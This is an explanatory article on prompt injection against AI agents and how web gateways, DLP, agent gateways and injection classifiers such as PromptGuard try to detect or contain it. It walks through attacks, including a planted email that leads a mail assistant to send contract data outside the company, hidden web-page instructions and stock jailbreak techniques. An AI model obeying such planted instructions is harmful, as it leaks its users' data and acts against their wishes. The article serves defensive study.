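# Detecting prompt injection and correlating agent actions at runtime: what these controls add to web gateways and data loss prevention

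## Agents, prompt injection, and what web gateways and DLP inspect

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It picks an action, such as searching a mailbox or opening a file, reads the result, and picks again until it finishes the task. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it acts against the wishes of its developer or user. An email, a web page, a shared document or a CV can contain such instructions.

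Many organisations already use web gateways and data loss prevention (DLP), both of which are older than agents, to monitor data entering and leaving the organisation. A web gateway is a proxy that inspects and filters traffic between an organisation's users and the internet. DLP software finds sensitive data and blocks its unauthorised transfer. Newer runtime controls operate while an agent is on a task, and inspect the text the model reads, the actions it requests and how one step leads to the next. How much these controls add depends on how an agent takes in text and what the older tools look for.

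### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the application around it does everything else. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model emits a structured request, the application runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation.

The application starts each round by assembling an input from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools the model may use, the conversation so far, and the user's request. The model responds with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call names a function and its arguments. For example, it might name a function that sends email and supply the address and body. The application runs the function and collects the tool output, which is the text or data the function returns. It then sends the model a new input containing the original messages, the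 model's response and the tool output, and the model chooses the next step. The loop normally ends when the model answers without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent that a developer has asked to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports the result in text. This takes four rounds, three with tool calls. A larger task can take dozens of calls, with the agent adjusting its approach after each result. The full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs on one task is called the agent's trajectory, and the stored record of it is called a trace.

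The application resends the conversation every round, so a sentence the agent read in its second step is still in the input at its tenth, unless the application has trimmed or condensed the history. Developers can add code that changes or blocks a tool call after the model requests it and before the application runs it. When that code blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message as the tool output and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Developers cannot always intercept calls this way, because Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application usually learns what ran only afterwards.

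### One input for instructions and data

The model processes that input, including the system prompt and the body of a stranger's email, as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments from which it predicts the next one. Chat formats put markers between the parts. In Anthropic's format, for example, tool output appears in a message with the user's role, inside a block labeled as a tool result. Developers also train models to give some parts more weight than others, but the models only learn a tendency to do this, and no rule in the software enforces it.

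In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older flaw. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor typed straight into a query, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query and the visitor's text separately and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. This works because the engine already handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C argues that detecting injections, training models to prefer instructions to data, and marking the data for the model are all attempts to add one. He judges, without claiming proof,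 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection has been.

Software developer Simon Willison hoped for the same cure in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the blog post that popularised the term "prompt injection". He wanted to call the model with one parameter for instructions and one or more for blocks of data. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post saying that his proposal was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

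### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Willison wrote the day after Riley Goodside had posted some examples with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside's prompt asked for a translation into French, but the text to translate contained a conflicting instruction. GPT-3 followed that instruction, and did so again when he added a warning to the prompt that the text might try to trick it. Developers were building real services the same way, by joining their own prompt and a user's words in one string. Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the flaw resembled SQL injection. Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble had already reported it to OpenAI that May as "command injection".

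Days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users soon embarrassed the startup by getting the bot to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This is direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the application's instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user, and puts instructions in material that a model will retrieve while serving the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Not what you've signed up for* on Bing Chat (which ran on GPT-4), code-completion engines, and applications they had built themselves on GPT-4. The attacker needed no access to the victim's system and could leave the text on a public web page, in an email, or in a passage that a user copies and pastes without reading closely. Text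 on a page that a human visitor could not see still affected the model. These demonstrations show that the attack works, but not how often.

One threat they listed was a personal assistant that can read emails, access private data and send emails. An attacker could use all three abilities by putting an instruction in an incoming message. They also foresaw a worm, since an email client that reads and sends mail can pass the injection on to the next victim. David C gives a more everyday example, in which an applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application.

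The problem is still open. In October 2025, writing about the launch of OpenAI's browser agent, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison's blog series *Prompt injection*, 2025).

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking as well, which Willison (2024) complained about in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself, as when a user coaxes a chatbot into giving advice that its maker trained it to refuse. However, the security vendor Pillar Security points out that two standard references classify jailbreaking as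 a form of prompt injection: the 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The difference matters to buyers of security products because a claim of "prompt injection protection" can cover any mix of the three. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something the model's maker has forbidden. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may want an ordinary action, such as forwarding a file.

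### The invoice example

The mail assistant that Greshake and colleagues imagined could easily be used in an office. In this example, an employee has an email assistant built on the loop above. It can search and read her mailbox, open the shared folders she can open, and send mail through the service her company has approved. Someone outside the company has sent her an email that looks like routine supplier correspondence but contains a request addressed to the assistant.

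1. The employee asks the assistant to summarise this month's supplier invoices.
2. The assistant searches her mailbox for invoices.
3. It reads the matching emails, one of which contains the planted request.
4. It opens a folder of contracts.
5. It sends a summary to an address outside the company through the approved mail service.

In step 3 of the loop, the planted request arrives as tool output, next to the genuine invoices. The application then runs the tool calls in steps 4 and 5 with the employee's permissions, without the outsider logging in to anything.

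### What a web gateway checks

Companies first ran web gateways as appliances in their data centres and routed their staff's web traffic through them. Akamai, which now sells a cloud version, says the original purposes were to filter out malware, enforce company and regulatory policy, and keep users off inappropriate sites.

When an employee clicks a link, the gateway first checks the address. Trinity Cyber, another vendor, describes large databases that sort websites into categories such as gambling, social media and known phishing domains. The gateway looks the site up, often with a live query to a threat-intelligence service, and allows or blocks the connection according to the organisation's rules. Anomali's *Secure Web Gateway (SWG)* also lists reputation scores and block lists as grounds for refusal. An allow list instead admits only what the organisation has approved in advance. Ericsson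 Cradlepoint describes the gateway comparing a link and its contents with what corporate policy approves.

If the address passes, the gateway next checks the content. Jimber's *Secure web gateway* reports that over 90% of web traffic is encrypted, and the gateway cannot read that traffic without decrypting it. It therefore sits between the employee and the website and ends the employee's encrypted connection itself, typically with a certificate that the organisation has installed as trusted on its own machines. It then scans the content and encrypts it again before sending it on.

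Once the gateway can read the content, it scans downloads for malware. The classic method compares each file with signatures, which are hashes or byte patterns taken from previously analyzed malicious files. The gateway can also detect what a person is doing on a site. Jimber contrasts looking at a LinkedIn profile with uploading a confidential document to a personal cloud account. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is a Secure Web Gateway (SWG)?* calls the gateway a checkpoint for outgoing and incoming traffic and mentions that some versions include DLP.

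These are all vendors' accounts of their own kind of product, and they agree closely. Engineers built the gateway for people using browsers. It checks whether a user may reach a site and whether the traffic carries anything recognised as malicious or forbidden.

### What DLP checks

DLP software looks for sensitive data moving across a network, sitting in storage, or in use on someone's machine, where it can block copying, printing or emailing. The main difficulty is recognizing sensitive data, such as a payroll file or a card number. DLP relies mostly on three techniques to do this.

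Pattern matching looks for data in a known format, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card number. Many harmless numbers also have sixteen digits, so the software applies a checksum test called the Luhn formula, which valid card numbers satisfy. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds the results to the remaining digits. It accepts the number only if the total is divisible by ten, which rules out about 90% of random digit strings. Rules often also require supporting words nearby, such as "expiry" or "card".

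Exact data matching looks for specific records in outgoing text. Security staff load a table of real data, such as customers' surnames and account numbers, and the software stores a hash of each value, a short code computed from it. It then hashes the values in outgoing text the same way and checks them against the stored hashes. A match on both a surname and the account number from the same row is much stronger evidence than a match on a surname alone, because it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

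Document fingerprinting protects whole texts, such as contracts or product designs. The software hashes many short, overlapping passages of a confidential document and stores the hashes. It then counts how many of them appear in each outgoing file. Pasting three pages of a contract into a new document can still trigger an alert, because the new document contains the same passages.

For each technique, someone must decide in advance what is sensitive by writing a pattern, loading a table or registering a document. DLP was designed to check whether material contains data the organisation has marked for protection, and whether the material may go to its destination. Vendors have since added AI features to both DLP and gateways.

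### Recall, false positives, attack success and utility

Tests of defences for agents often use four measures. The first two, recall and the false positive rate, describe a detector on its own. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. If a test set holds 200 emails with injections and the detector flags 180, recall is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, so 50 alarms on 10,000 ordinary emails is a rate of 0.5%. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both figures, so recall is of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

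Attack success rate and utility describe the whole agent with its defences in place. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

An agent's attack success rate cannbe calculated from the detector's recall alone. If a detector with 90% recall blocks everything it flags, 10 of 100 attempted injections get through. The attack success rate is then zero if the agent ignores all ten and 10% if it obeys all ten. The rate depends on whether the injections that escape the detector also work on the agent, and an attacker who can experiment will look for injections that do both.

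False alarms add up over a task, so even a low error rate per tool output can interrupt many long tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs and stops the task each time, a task with 18 tool calls has about a 16.5% chance of being stopped by mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁸), assuming the errors are independent.

### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates applications where an agent does office chores and some of the data it reads contains injections. Each simulated environment has tools and a state (the current contents of the inbox, calendar, bank account and so on) that the tools read and change. A user task is a request with a correct outcome, such as counting the appointments on a given day. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to forward a security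 code. Each security test pairs one user task with one injection task, and the benchmark covers every such pair within each environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
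| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The injections sit in placeholders in the data that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will read while solving the task. To ensure that it does, each user task comes with a reference sequence of the tool calls it requires. The longest sequence has 18 calls.

Each task has its own scoring function, which checks the state afterwards, and for user tasks the agent's answer too, and returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the result, as some earlier benchmarks did, because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent still solves the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share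 of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

Their scores from 2024 are out of date because they cover models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, but the pattern is useful for interpreting later figures. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak model that falls for an injection often fails to carry out the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a lack of capability, so it should be read alongside benign utility. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because attackers there control a large part of what the tools return. One travel attack, which required the agent to make an expensive booking and also leak personal data, never fully succeeded.

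Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs, so the collection seems to have grown since the first version. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark.

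The scores also need to come from the same attack. Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add attacks, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but fails against the next. An adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence it faces, is a harder test, and scores on the benchmark's original attacks do not cover it. The 2024 design also gives the agent one task at a time with a fresh context, so it does not test an assistant that keeps its history between requests. In such an assistant, an instruction read on Monday could take effect on Thursday, when a task calls for the tools the instruction needs.

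## The case for extending gateways and DLP to agents

Companies that have run DLP for years have already done much of the slow work of protecting data. As examples of this work, Symantec's *Stopping Data Leaks at the Speed of AI* lists tuned detection rules, tables of customer records for exact matching, fingerprints of classified documents, and procedures that send each violation to the right team. Symantec, which sells DLP software, argues that agents change where sensitive data moves but not what it looks like, so a company should keep its rules and security staff and add scanners where agents exchange text with models and tools.

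### Why start with the tools a company already has

The best argument for this plan is that it does not depend on the agent behaving well. Suppose the invoice assistant from the earlier example has obeyed the planted email and is about to send a supplier's account number to a stranger. If the company has loaded that number into its exact-match table, a scanner can block the outgoing message, because the wording of the attacker's email does not change the result of a checksum or hash comparison. Scanning at the network also saves each development team from building its own checks, and Symantec says it works with any agent model or framework.

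Web gateways also cover AI services that nobody approved. If staff traffic already passes through the gateway, a new chatbot appears in the logs the first time an employee opens it. Such use is common. In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, cited in IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, 32% of people who use AI at work had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, argues in *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025) that banning AI only pushes staff towards unapproved tools. It calls DLP the first and most critical layer, because a company may never fully remove data that has entered a provider's logs or training set. It also recommends scanning at the network to fill gaps left by software on laptops and inside applications.

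However, many companies block little with DLP. The same alliance surveyed more than 433 IT professionals for a report released in October 2026. According to IT Brew, DLP blocked only 16% of the reported detections before data left, and companies caught just over a third afterwards. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report on how often employees sent sensitive data to AI tools. The alliance ran the survey with Jazz, which sells AI-based DLP and benefits if older products look weak. Still, an agent can read a file and send it within seconds, so a company that uses DLP mainly to investigate leaks would have to start blocking them before extending DLP to agents would protect it.

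### Capturing prompts in web chat tools

Vendors first extended DLP to chatbots that employees use in a browser. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes AI prompt protection, a DLP feature then in beta that worked with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity.

Chatbot services often use undocumented private interfaces, so a gateway needs more than decrypted traffic to find the prompt. Cloudflare therefore maintains a map of each supported service. The gateway matches each request to a service and an action, such as sending a prompt to ChatGPT. The DLP engine then applies that service's decoding rules to extract the prompt, the response and a conversation identifier. ChatGPT returns its answer in small fragments, which the engine rejoins.

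Several models then sort each prompt into topics under two headings, "content" and "intent". Content is what the user supplies, so a prompt that includes a home address counts as containing personal information. Intent is what the user wants back, so a request for a named woman's address and date of birth counts as seeking personal information, even though it contains little. Classic DLP patterns have no equivalent of intent. An administrator can combine topics with staff groups, for example to let the human resources team, but not engineers, request personal data.

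One of the classifiers, Llama3-70B, is a general language model, so it loses some of the advantage of fixed rules and is itself open to prompt injection. Cloudflare acknowledges that a prompt containing a customer's address could mislead it by adding that the address is not personal information. Cloudflare runs it alongside Presidio, a specialised tool for finding personal data, and Promptguard2, which looks for malicious prompts. If a model fails to follow its instructions, the system may reuse the categories it gave to similar earlier prompts.

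Prompt capture covers an employee's conversation with a chatbot, but not what the chatbot's provider then does on its own servers. Forcepoint's *Agentic AI Security* warns that agents on AI platforms can call business applications such as Salesforce just as an employee would, without any DLP inspection. Forcepoint, like Symantec, sells DLP and proposes an agent gateway as the solution.

### One tool call through an agent gateway

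An agent gateway is a proxy that carries an agent's model calls and tool calls. Google sells one as part of its platform for building agents. It handles traffic from users and their software to the agent, and from the agent to models, tools and other agents. Outside companies can attach their own scanners. *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance* (Verma and Katkade, May 2026) names fourteen partners, including Symantec's owner Broadcom and the web gateway vendors Netskope, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

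Symantec's integration is in early access, so the company's description shows a design rather than customer results. Symantec is adapting an extension that already inspects traffic on Google's load balancers. Suppose the company in the invoice example built its assistant on Google's platform, and the assistant sends mail through a tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the last step of the attack, the assistant calls this tool to send a message to an outside address.

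1. The platform routes the request to the gateway instead of directly to the mail tool.
2. The gateway checks whether this agent may use this tool. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* says that administrators can grant access by tool name and by whether a tool only reads or also writes. By default, the gateway blocks remote tools that nobody has added to the company's registry.
3. The gateway streams the full body of the request to Symantec's extension, including the recipient and the text of the message.
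4. The extension extracts the content and tests it against the company's DLP policies, using patterns, exact matching and document fingerprints.
5. The extension returns one of three decisions: block the request, remove the sensitive fields and keep the rest, or allow it and log it.
6. The gateway carries out the decision. If it blocks the request, the agent receives a notice of a policy violation. If it allows the request, the tool runs, and the tool's response goes through the same inspection on its way back.

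The assistant has permission to send mail and the mail tool is in the registry, so the attack passes step 2. The gateway would then block or redact a message containing a supplier's account number from the loaded table. But it might let through a summary of contract terms in the assistant's own words, which could share too few passages with the registered contracts to match a fingerprint. The same scanner had already checked the planted email as a tool output and found no sensitive data, because the email contained no customer records. Symantec leaves detecting such emails to Model Armor, Google's own scanner, which includes an injection detector and runs on the same gateway.

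Forcepoint (2026) launched its AI Data Security platform in July. Its agent gateway sits between agents and business applications. According to Channel Insider's *Forcepoint Launches New AI Data Security Platform*, the gateway can protect individual fields in applications such as Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and Jira. Forcepoint says agents never hold their own logins for these applications and instead get short-lived tokens that an administrator can revoke. This makes the gateway harder to bypass, since an agent that found another route to Salesforce would have no password there. Forcepoint also requires a person to approve sensitive writes and deletions. If a company applied that rule to outgoing mail, the employee in the example might notice the strange address.

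A gateway can also keep sensitive data from reaching the model. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends tokenisation, in which a gateway replaces names, account numbers and other sensitive values with placeholders before a prompt reaches the model, and restores the originals only for authorised users. A deceived agent could then leak only the placeholders, unless a later step restored the original values in the outgoing message. The alliance suggests targets of missing fewer than 1% of sensitive values and adding less than 250 milliseconds to 99% of requests, but it reports no tests against them.

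### What the traffic has to look like

All of this requires the agent's traffic to pass through the gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, Google's agent hosting service, Agent Runtime, routes traffic this way automatically once a developer has attached the agent to a gateway. Administrators can restrict agents to approved gateways. For agents that a company hosts itself, Google Cloud's *Networking patterns for self hosted agents* proposes using the open-source proxy Envoy as the gateway. The company then has to block any routes that bypass the gateway. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* treats direct network access as a danger because it lets actions caused by a prompt injection or a model error reach tools unchecked.

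Traffic can also pass through a gateway without a scanner reading it. Google's gateway handles only HTTP traffic, and it can identify individual tool names only in MCP traffic. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* says that, for traffic between users and agents, the gateway sends Model Armor only certain requests, all of them addressed to agents built with Google's own development kit. Messages from users to agents built with LangChain, a popular alternative, are therefore not scanned. A buyer needs to know which messages reach each scanner, and a diagram that shows all traffic passing through the gateway does not include that information.

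The gateway must also decrypt the traffic, which an agent gateway does the same way as a web gateway. Google's version cannot connect to destinations that use self-signed certificates, which some companies have on internal servers. The scanner also needs decoding rules for web chat tools. Cloudflare's feature can read prompts only for the services it supports, though an ordinary gateway can still block an unapproved chatbot by its address.

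Finally, the rules depend on identifying who is acting. Cloudflare's rules use the employee's group, while Google's gateway authorises calls by the agent's identity, a cryptographic credential separate from any person's login. If an agent uses an employee's login, the gateway may be unable to tell its actions from hers, and a rule for agents would never apply. Forcepoint says it records both the agent and the person who started it. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that in August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance calling for each agent to have its own identity, with short-lived credentials and no network access by default. In May the centre and agencies from four other countries had called for a central point that decides on every agent action, which is the role agent gateways are meant to fill.

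### Agents in someone else's cloud and on laptops

Many agents do not meet these conditions. Some run inside a provider's cloud service, where data may pass between the model, tools and files without crossing the customer's network. Others run on an employee's laptop. A coding agent there may read and edit local files without sending any tool traffic over the network, although its requests to a remote model still cross it.

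For agents that run in a provider's cloud, DLP vendors propose getting activity data from the provider instead of tapping traffic. Forcepoint, for example, uses Anthropic's Compliance API to monitor activity in Claude Enterprise and the Claude Platform. The customer then depends on what the provider records and shares, and can stop an action in progress only if the provider offers a way to do so.

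For laptops, the vendors install software on the machine. Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* (2026) describes one such product, which Cyberhaven says captures prompts, tool calls, file reads and responses, ties each action to a person or system, and stops sensitive data before it leaves. Cyberhaven also says that adoption of agent applications running on employees' machines doubled in a year to 60% in May 2026. The figure is the vendor's own, but it suggests why a network gateway alone would miss a lot. This software covers only devices that the company manages, so it doesn't cover an employee's personal laptop.

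These replies expand the original proposal. A web gateway can find unapproved chatbots but cannot follow the tool calls behind them. An agent gateway can inspect those calls, but only for agents that someone has connected to it. Writing for Akamai, Sundaram similarly argues in *Our Vision for Securing the AI Agents Your Business Builds* that an agent platform's built-in controls cover only that platform's own agents. A company that wants full coverage needs several collection points and a way to apply the same policies at each. It can reuse its DLP rules, which Forcepoint says extend to AI channels without new classifiers, but it still has to connect the agents.

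### Independent tests

Nearly all the evidence that these extensions work comes from the companies selling them. Two testing firms have published methods that could produce independent evidence. SecureIQLab released its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) in March, and NSS Labs (2026) released a method in April that covers data exfiltration and tool calls as well as prompt injection. The NSS Labs tests use hundreds of thousands of attack variations, and vendors do not see all the test cases beforehand. Neither firm appears to have published results for agent gateways or DLP using these methods.

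The existing results measure something else. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gives Zscaler's cloud gateway a score of 98.85% for stopping conventional threats. SecureIQLab tested prompt injection against twelve products that protect companies' web applications. Nine scored 100% and the lowest scored 35%, so products in one category can differ greatly. The security consultancy NCC Group assessed an agent gateway made by the British firm FIOR. Biometric Update reports that NCC Group examined 72 of the maker's security claims and found none unmet, with doubt about one area, accessibility. The assessment did not measure how many attacks or leaks the gateway would catch.

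### Scoring one message at a time

In Symantec's design, the scanner gives a separate verdict on each request or response. In the invoice example, it inspects an incoming email, then some contracts, and later an outgoing message. Each can pass if its own content breaks no rule. The verdict on the last message does not reflect that the employee asked only for a summary of invoices, or that the recipient's address came from a stranger's email. The same gap exists without an attack, because a rule that triggers on ten customer records in one message will not trigger when an agent sends one record in each of fifty messages.

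The gateway often has the missing information, because each full model request it receives contains the employee's instruction, the planted text and the earlier tool calls. A DLP scanner searches that text for account numbers and registered passages, but it does not compare the employee's instruction with the tool call that follows. Google's gateway also attaches a trace ID that links the log entries for one request across several services, and Cloudflare logs a conversation ID. Staff can use these IDs to reconstruct what happened, but the IDs do not affect whether the gateway blocks the next message.

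Some vendors are trying to close the gap. Google Cloud offers policies against "toxic combinations of tools", which require looking at more than one call. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) describes a product that infers the purpose of a task, checks each action against that purpose and the actions before it, and then reviews the whole session. Bedrock Data's chief executive, Bruno Kurtic, says that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but if he is right, a gateway that applies a company's current DLP rules to each message separately would let much of that activity through.

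## The case for classifying what the model reads

In the invoice example, the planted email passed the DLP scanner because it contained no customer records. An injection detector scans the same email for text written to instruct the agent. If it finds any, the application can drop the email, warn the agent or ask a person before the agent chooses its next tool call.

The main argument for checking at this point is that the detector does not need information about the attacker's goal. A DLP rule can stop an account number from leaving, but it has nothing to match when the injected instruction is to delete a calendar entry or approve a job applicant. Removing the injected text prevents all of these attacks, in this round and in every later one.

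*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes Meta's open-source security tools for agents. In one example, an AI travel agent opens a review page that contains a hidden instruction. If the detector flags the instruction, the application drops the page, and the agent never prepares the web request that would have sent the user's chat history to the attacker.

This approach needs a detector on the user's messages, to catch direct injections and jailbreaks, and on every tool output, to catch indirect injections. A detector that checked only the user's messages would miss the invoice attack, because the employee's request is harmless.

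### Small classifiers trained on labelled text

One kind of detector is a small language model, already trained on general text, that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples. Meta's PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its harmless training examples include web pages, user prompts and normal instructions to language models. Its malicious ones include known injections and jailbreaks, synthetic attacks, and attacks that Meta's testers had tried on earlier versions. Meta also changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on harmless text unlike anything in the training set.

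Once trained, the classifier works in four steps:

1. The application takes a new piece of text, such as an email that a tool has just returned, and splits it into chunks short enough for the classifier. Overlapping chunks reduce the risk of cutting an instruction in half.
2. The classifier gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1.
3. The application compares each score with a threshold.
4. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the application drops the text, adds a warning or sends it for a second check.

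False alarms add up across the chunks of a long document, as they do across the tool calls of a long task, so a threshold chosen using short chat messages may be too low for contracts and web pages.

### How PromptGuard 1 combined a high AUC with low recall

Meta tested three versions on a private jailbreak benchmark, which it built from datasets it had not used in training. The multilingual test used the same material, machine-translated into eight more languages.

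| Model | AUC, English | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUC, multilingual | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | .987 | 21.2% | .983 | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | .98 | 97.5% | .995 | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | .995 | 88.7% | .942 | 19.3 ms |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. PromptGuard 1 has an excellent AUC, slightly higher in English than that of the larger version 2, but PromptGuard 1 missed almost four in five attacks at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

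Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks. Twenty of the harmless prompts look suspicious and get very high scores. Twenty-one attacks score higher than those twenty, and the other 79 score below them but above the remaining 980 harmless prompts. The AUC is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.98, or about 0.984, because every attack outscores at least 98% of the harmless prompts. But a 1% false positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must fall among the scores of the twenty suspicious prompts. It therefore misses the 79 lower-scoring attacks, and recall is 21%.

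AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no company would use because they flag a tenth or half of all harmless text. A few harmless items with high scores barely change AUC but can sharply reduce recall when the threshold is set to allow very few false positives. Conversely, a detector that gives very low scores to the few attacks it misses will have a lower AUC even if it catches nearly all the others. This could explain why the 86M version has a lower AUC but much higher recall. A buyer should ask for recall at a stated false positive rate, measured on the kind of text the agent will read.

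Jailbreak prompts differ from tool outputs, so Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta also tested PromptGuard 2 on AgentDojo. They replayed recorded runs of ten models from 2024 and counted an attack as prevented if the detector raised an alarm at any point in the recording. The 86M version cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The 22M version cut attack success by 41% with no loss of utility. These reductions are useful, but about 43% of the attacks that had worked without a defence still worked with the larger model. The recorded attacks all used one style of injection, and the researchers warn that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

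### Injection detection and intent classification

PromptGuard 1 had a broader target than its successor. Meta designed it to catch both jailbreaks and goal hijacking, in which injected text diverts an agent from its task. Much of the text used for goal hijacking contains no suspicious phrasing. Without information about the user's request or the application's purpose, the classifier raised too many false alarms.

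Meta therefore narrowed version 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, assigning it a role that has no rules, or imitating the formatting of a system prompt. Attackers repeat these techniques with similar wording, so a small model can learn to recognise them. Meta's private benchmark tests for the same techniques, so the 97.5% recall does not measure how well the model detects goal hijacking by an ordinary-looking request.

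A classifier that reads only a sentence cannot always tell whether obeying it would do harm. An email might say, "Please send a copy of the contract to our accountant." If an employee has asked her assistant to deal with the requests in this email, and it is from a client, she may want the assistant to send the contract. If she has asked only for a summary of this month's invoices, and the email is from a stranger, obeying it would leak the contract. The classifier has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same score and will be wrong in one of them wherever the threshold is set. More training on sentences alone cannot fix this.

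Injection detection checks whether a text contains an instruction planted for the agent, while intent classification assesses what a request is meant to achieve and whether that is allowed. The two overlap when an attacker uses wording that no honest correspondent would use, and PromptGuard 2 concentrates on those cases. To assess a polite request in ordinary language, a detector needs information about the agent's task.

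Even the definition of an injection can depend on the task. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines it as text in a tool output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By this definition, a colleague's email asking the user to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop is not an injection, because the request addresses a person. Ordinary mailboxes contain many such requests, and each is still an instruction in a tool output when the agent reads it.

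Developers can give a classifier some of the missing context. This is simplest for messages from the user, because the person typing is also the one whose intent matters. Cloudflare's prompt topics, for example, sort employees' messages by what they seek. For text from third parties, one option is to train a detector for each application. *CAPTURE* (2025) does this for Python programming, films and stocks, using attacks and harmless requests written for each subject. Such a detector can learn that a request about wire transfers is odd in a film guide, but to account for what a particular employee wants at the moment, it would need her request along with the text. Meta instead uses a separate tool, AlignmentCheck, to compare the agent's actions with the user's request.

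### Using a language model as the detector

A developer can also use a general language model as a detector without training it. The application puts the suspect text into a prompt and asks the model to answer yes or no to whether the text contains instructions aimed at an AI system. To change the policy, the developer only has to edit the prompt. The prompt can also include the user's request, so the same model can judge intent.

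This takes about a second per item, according to figures that Kale and Vishwanath cite, compared with less than a tenth of a second for PromptGuard to score one chunk. The detector is also open to prompt injection, like the language model in Cloudflare's prompt feature. Deployed systems often limit the delay by running a fast filter on everything and sending only what it flags to a slower model.

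Known-answer tests turn this vulnerability into a way of detecting injections. Instead of asking a language model for its opinion of the text, the application gives it a small job and checks whether the text gets in the way. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes one version:

1. The defender generates a random secret key, seven characters long in the researchers' experiments.
2. The application writes a prompt that tells a detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, then appends the suspect text.
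3. It runs the detection model and searches the output for the key.
4. If the key is missing, it labels the text as contaminated. If the key is there, it labels the text as clean.

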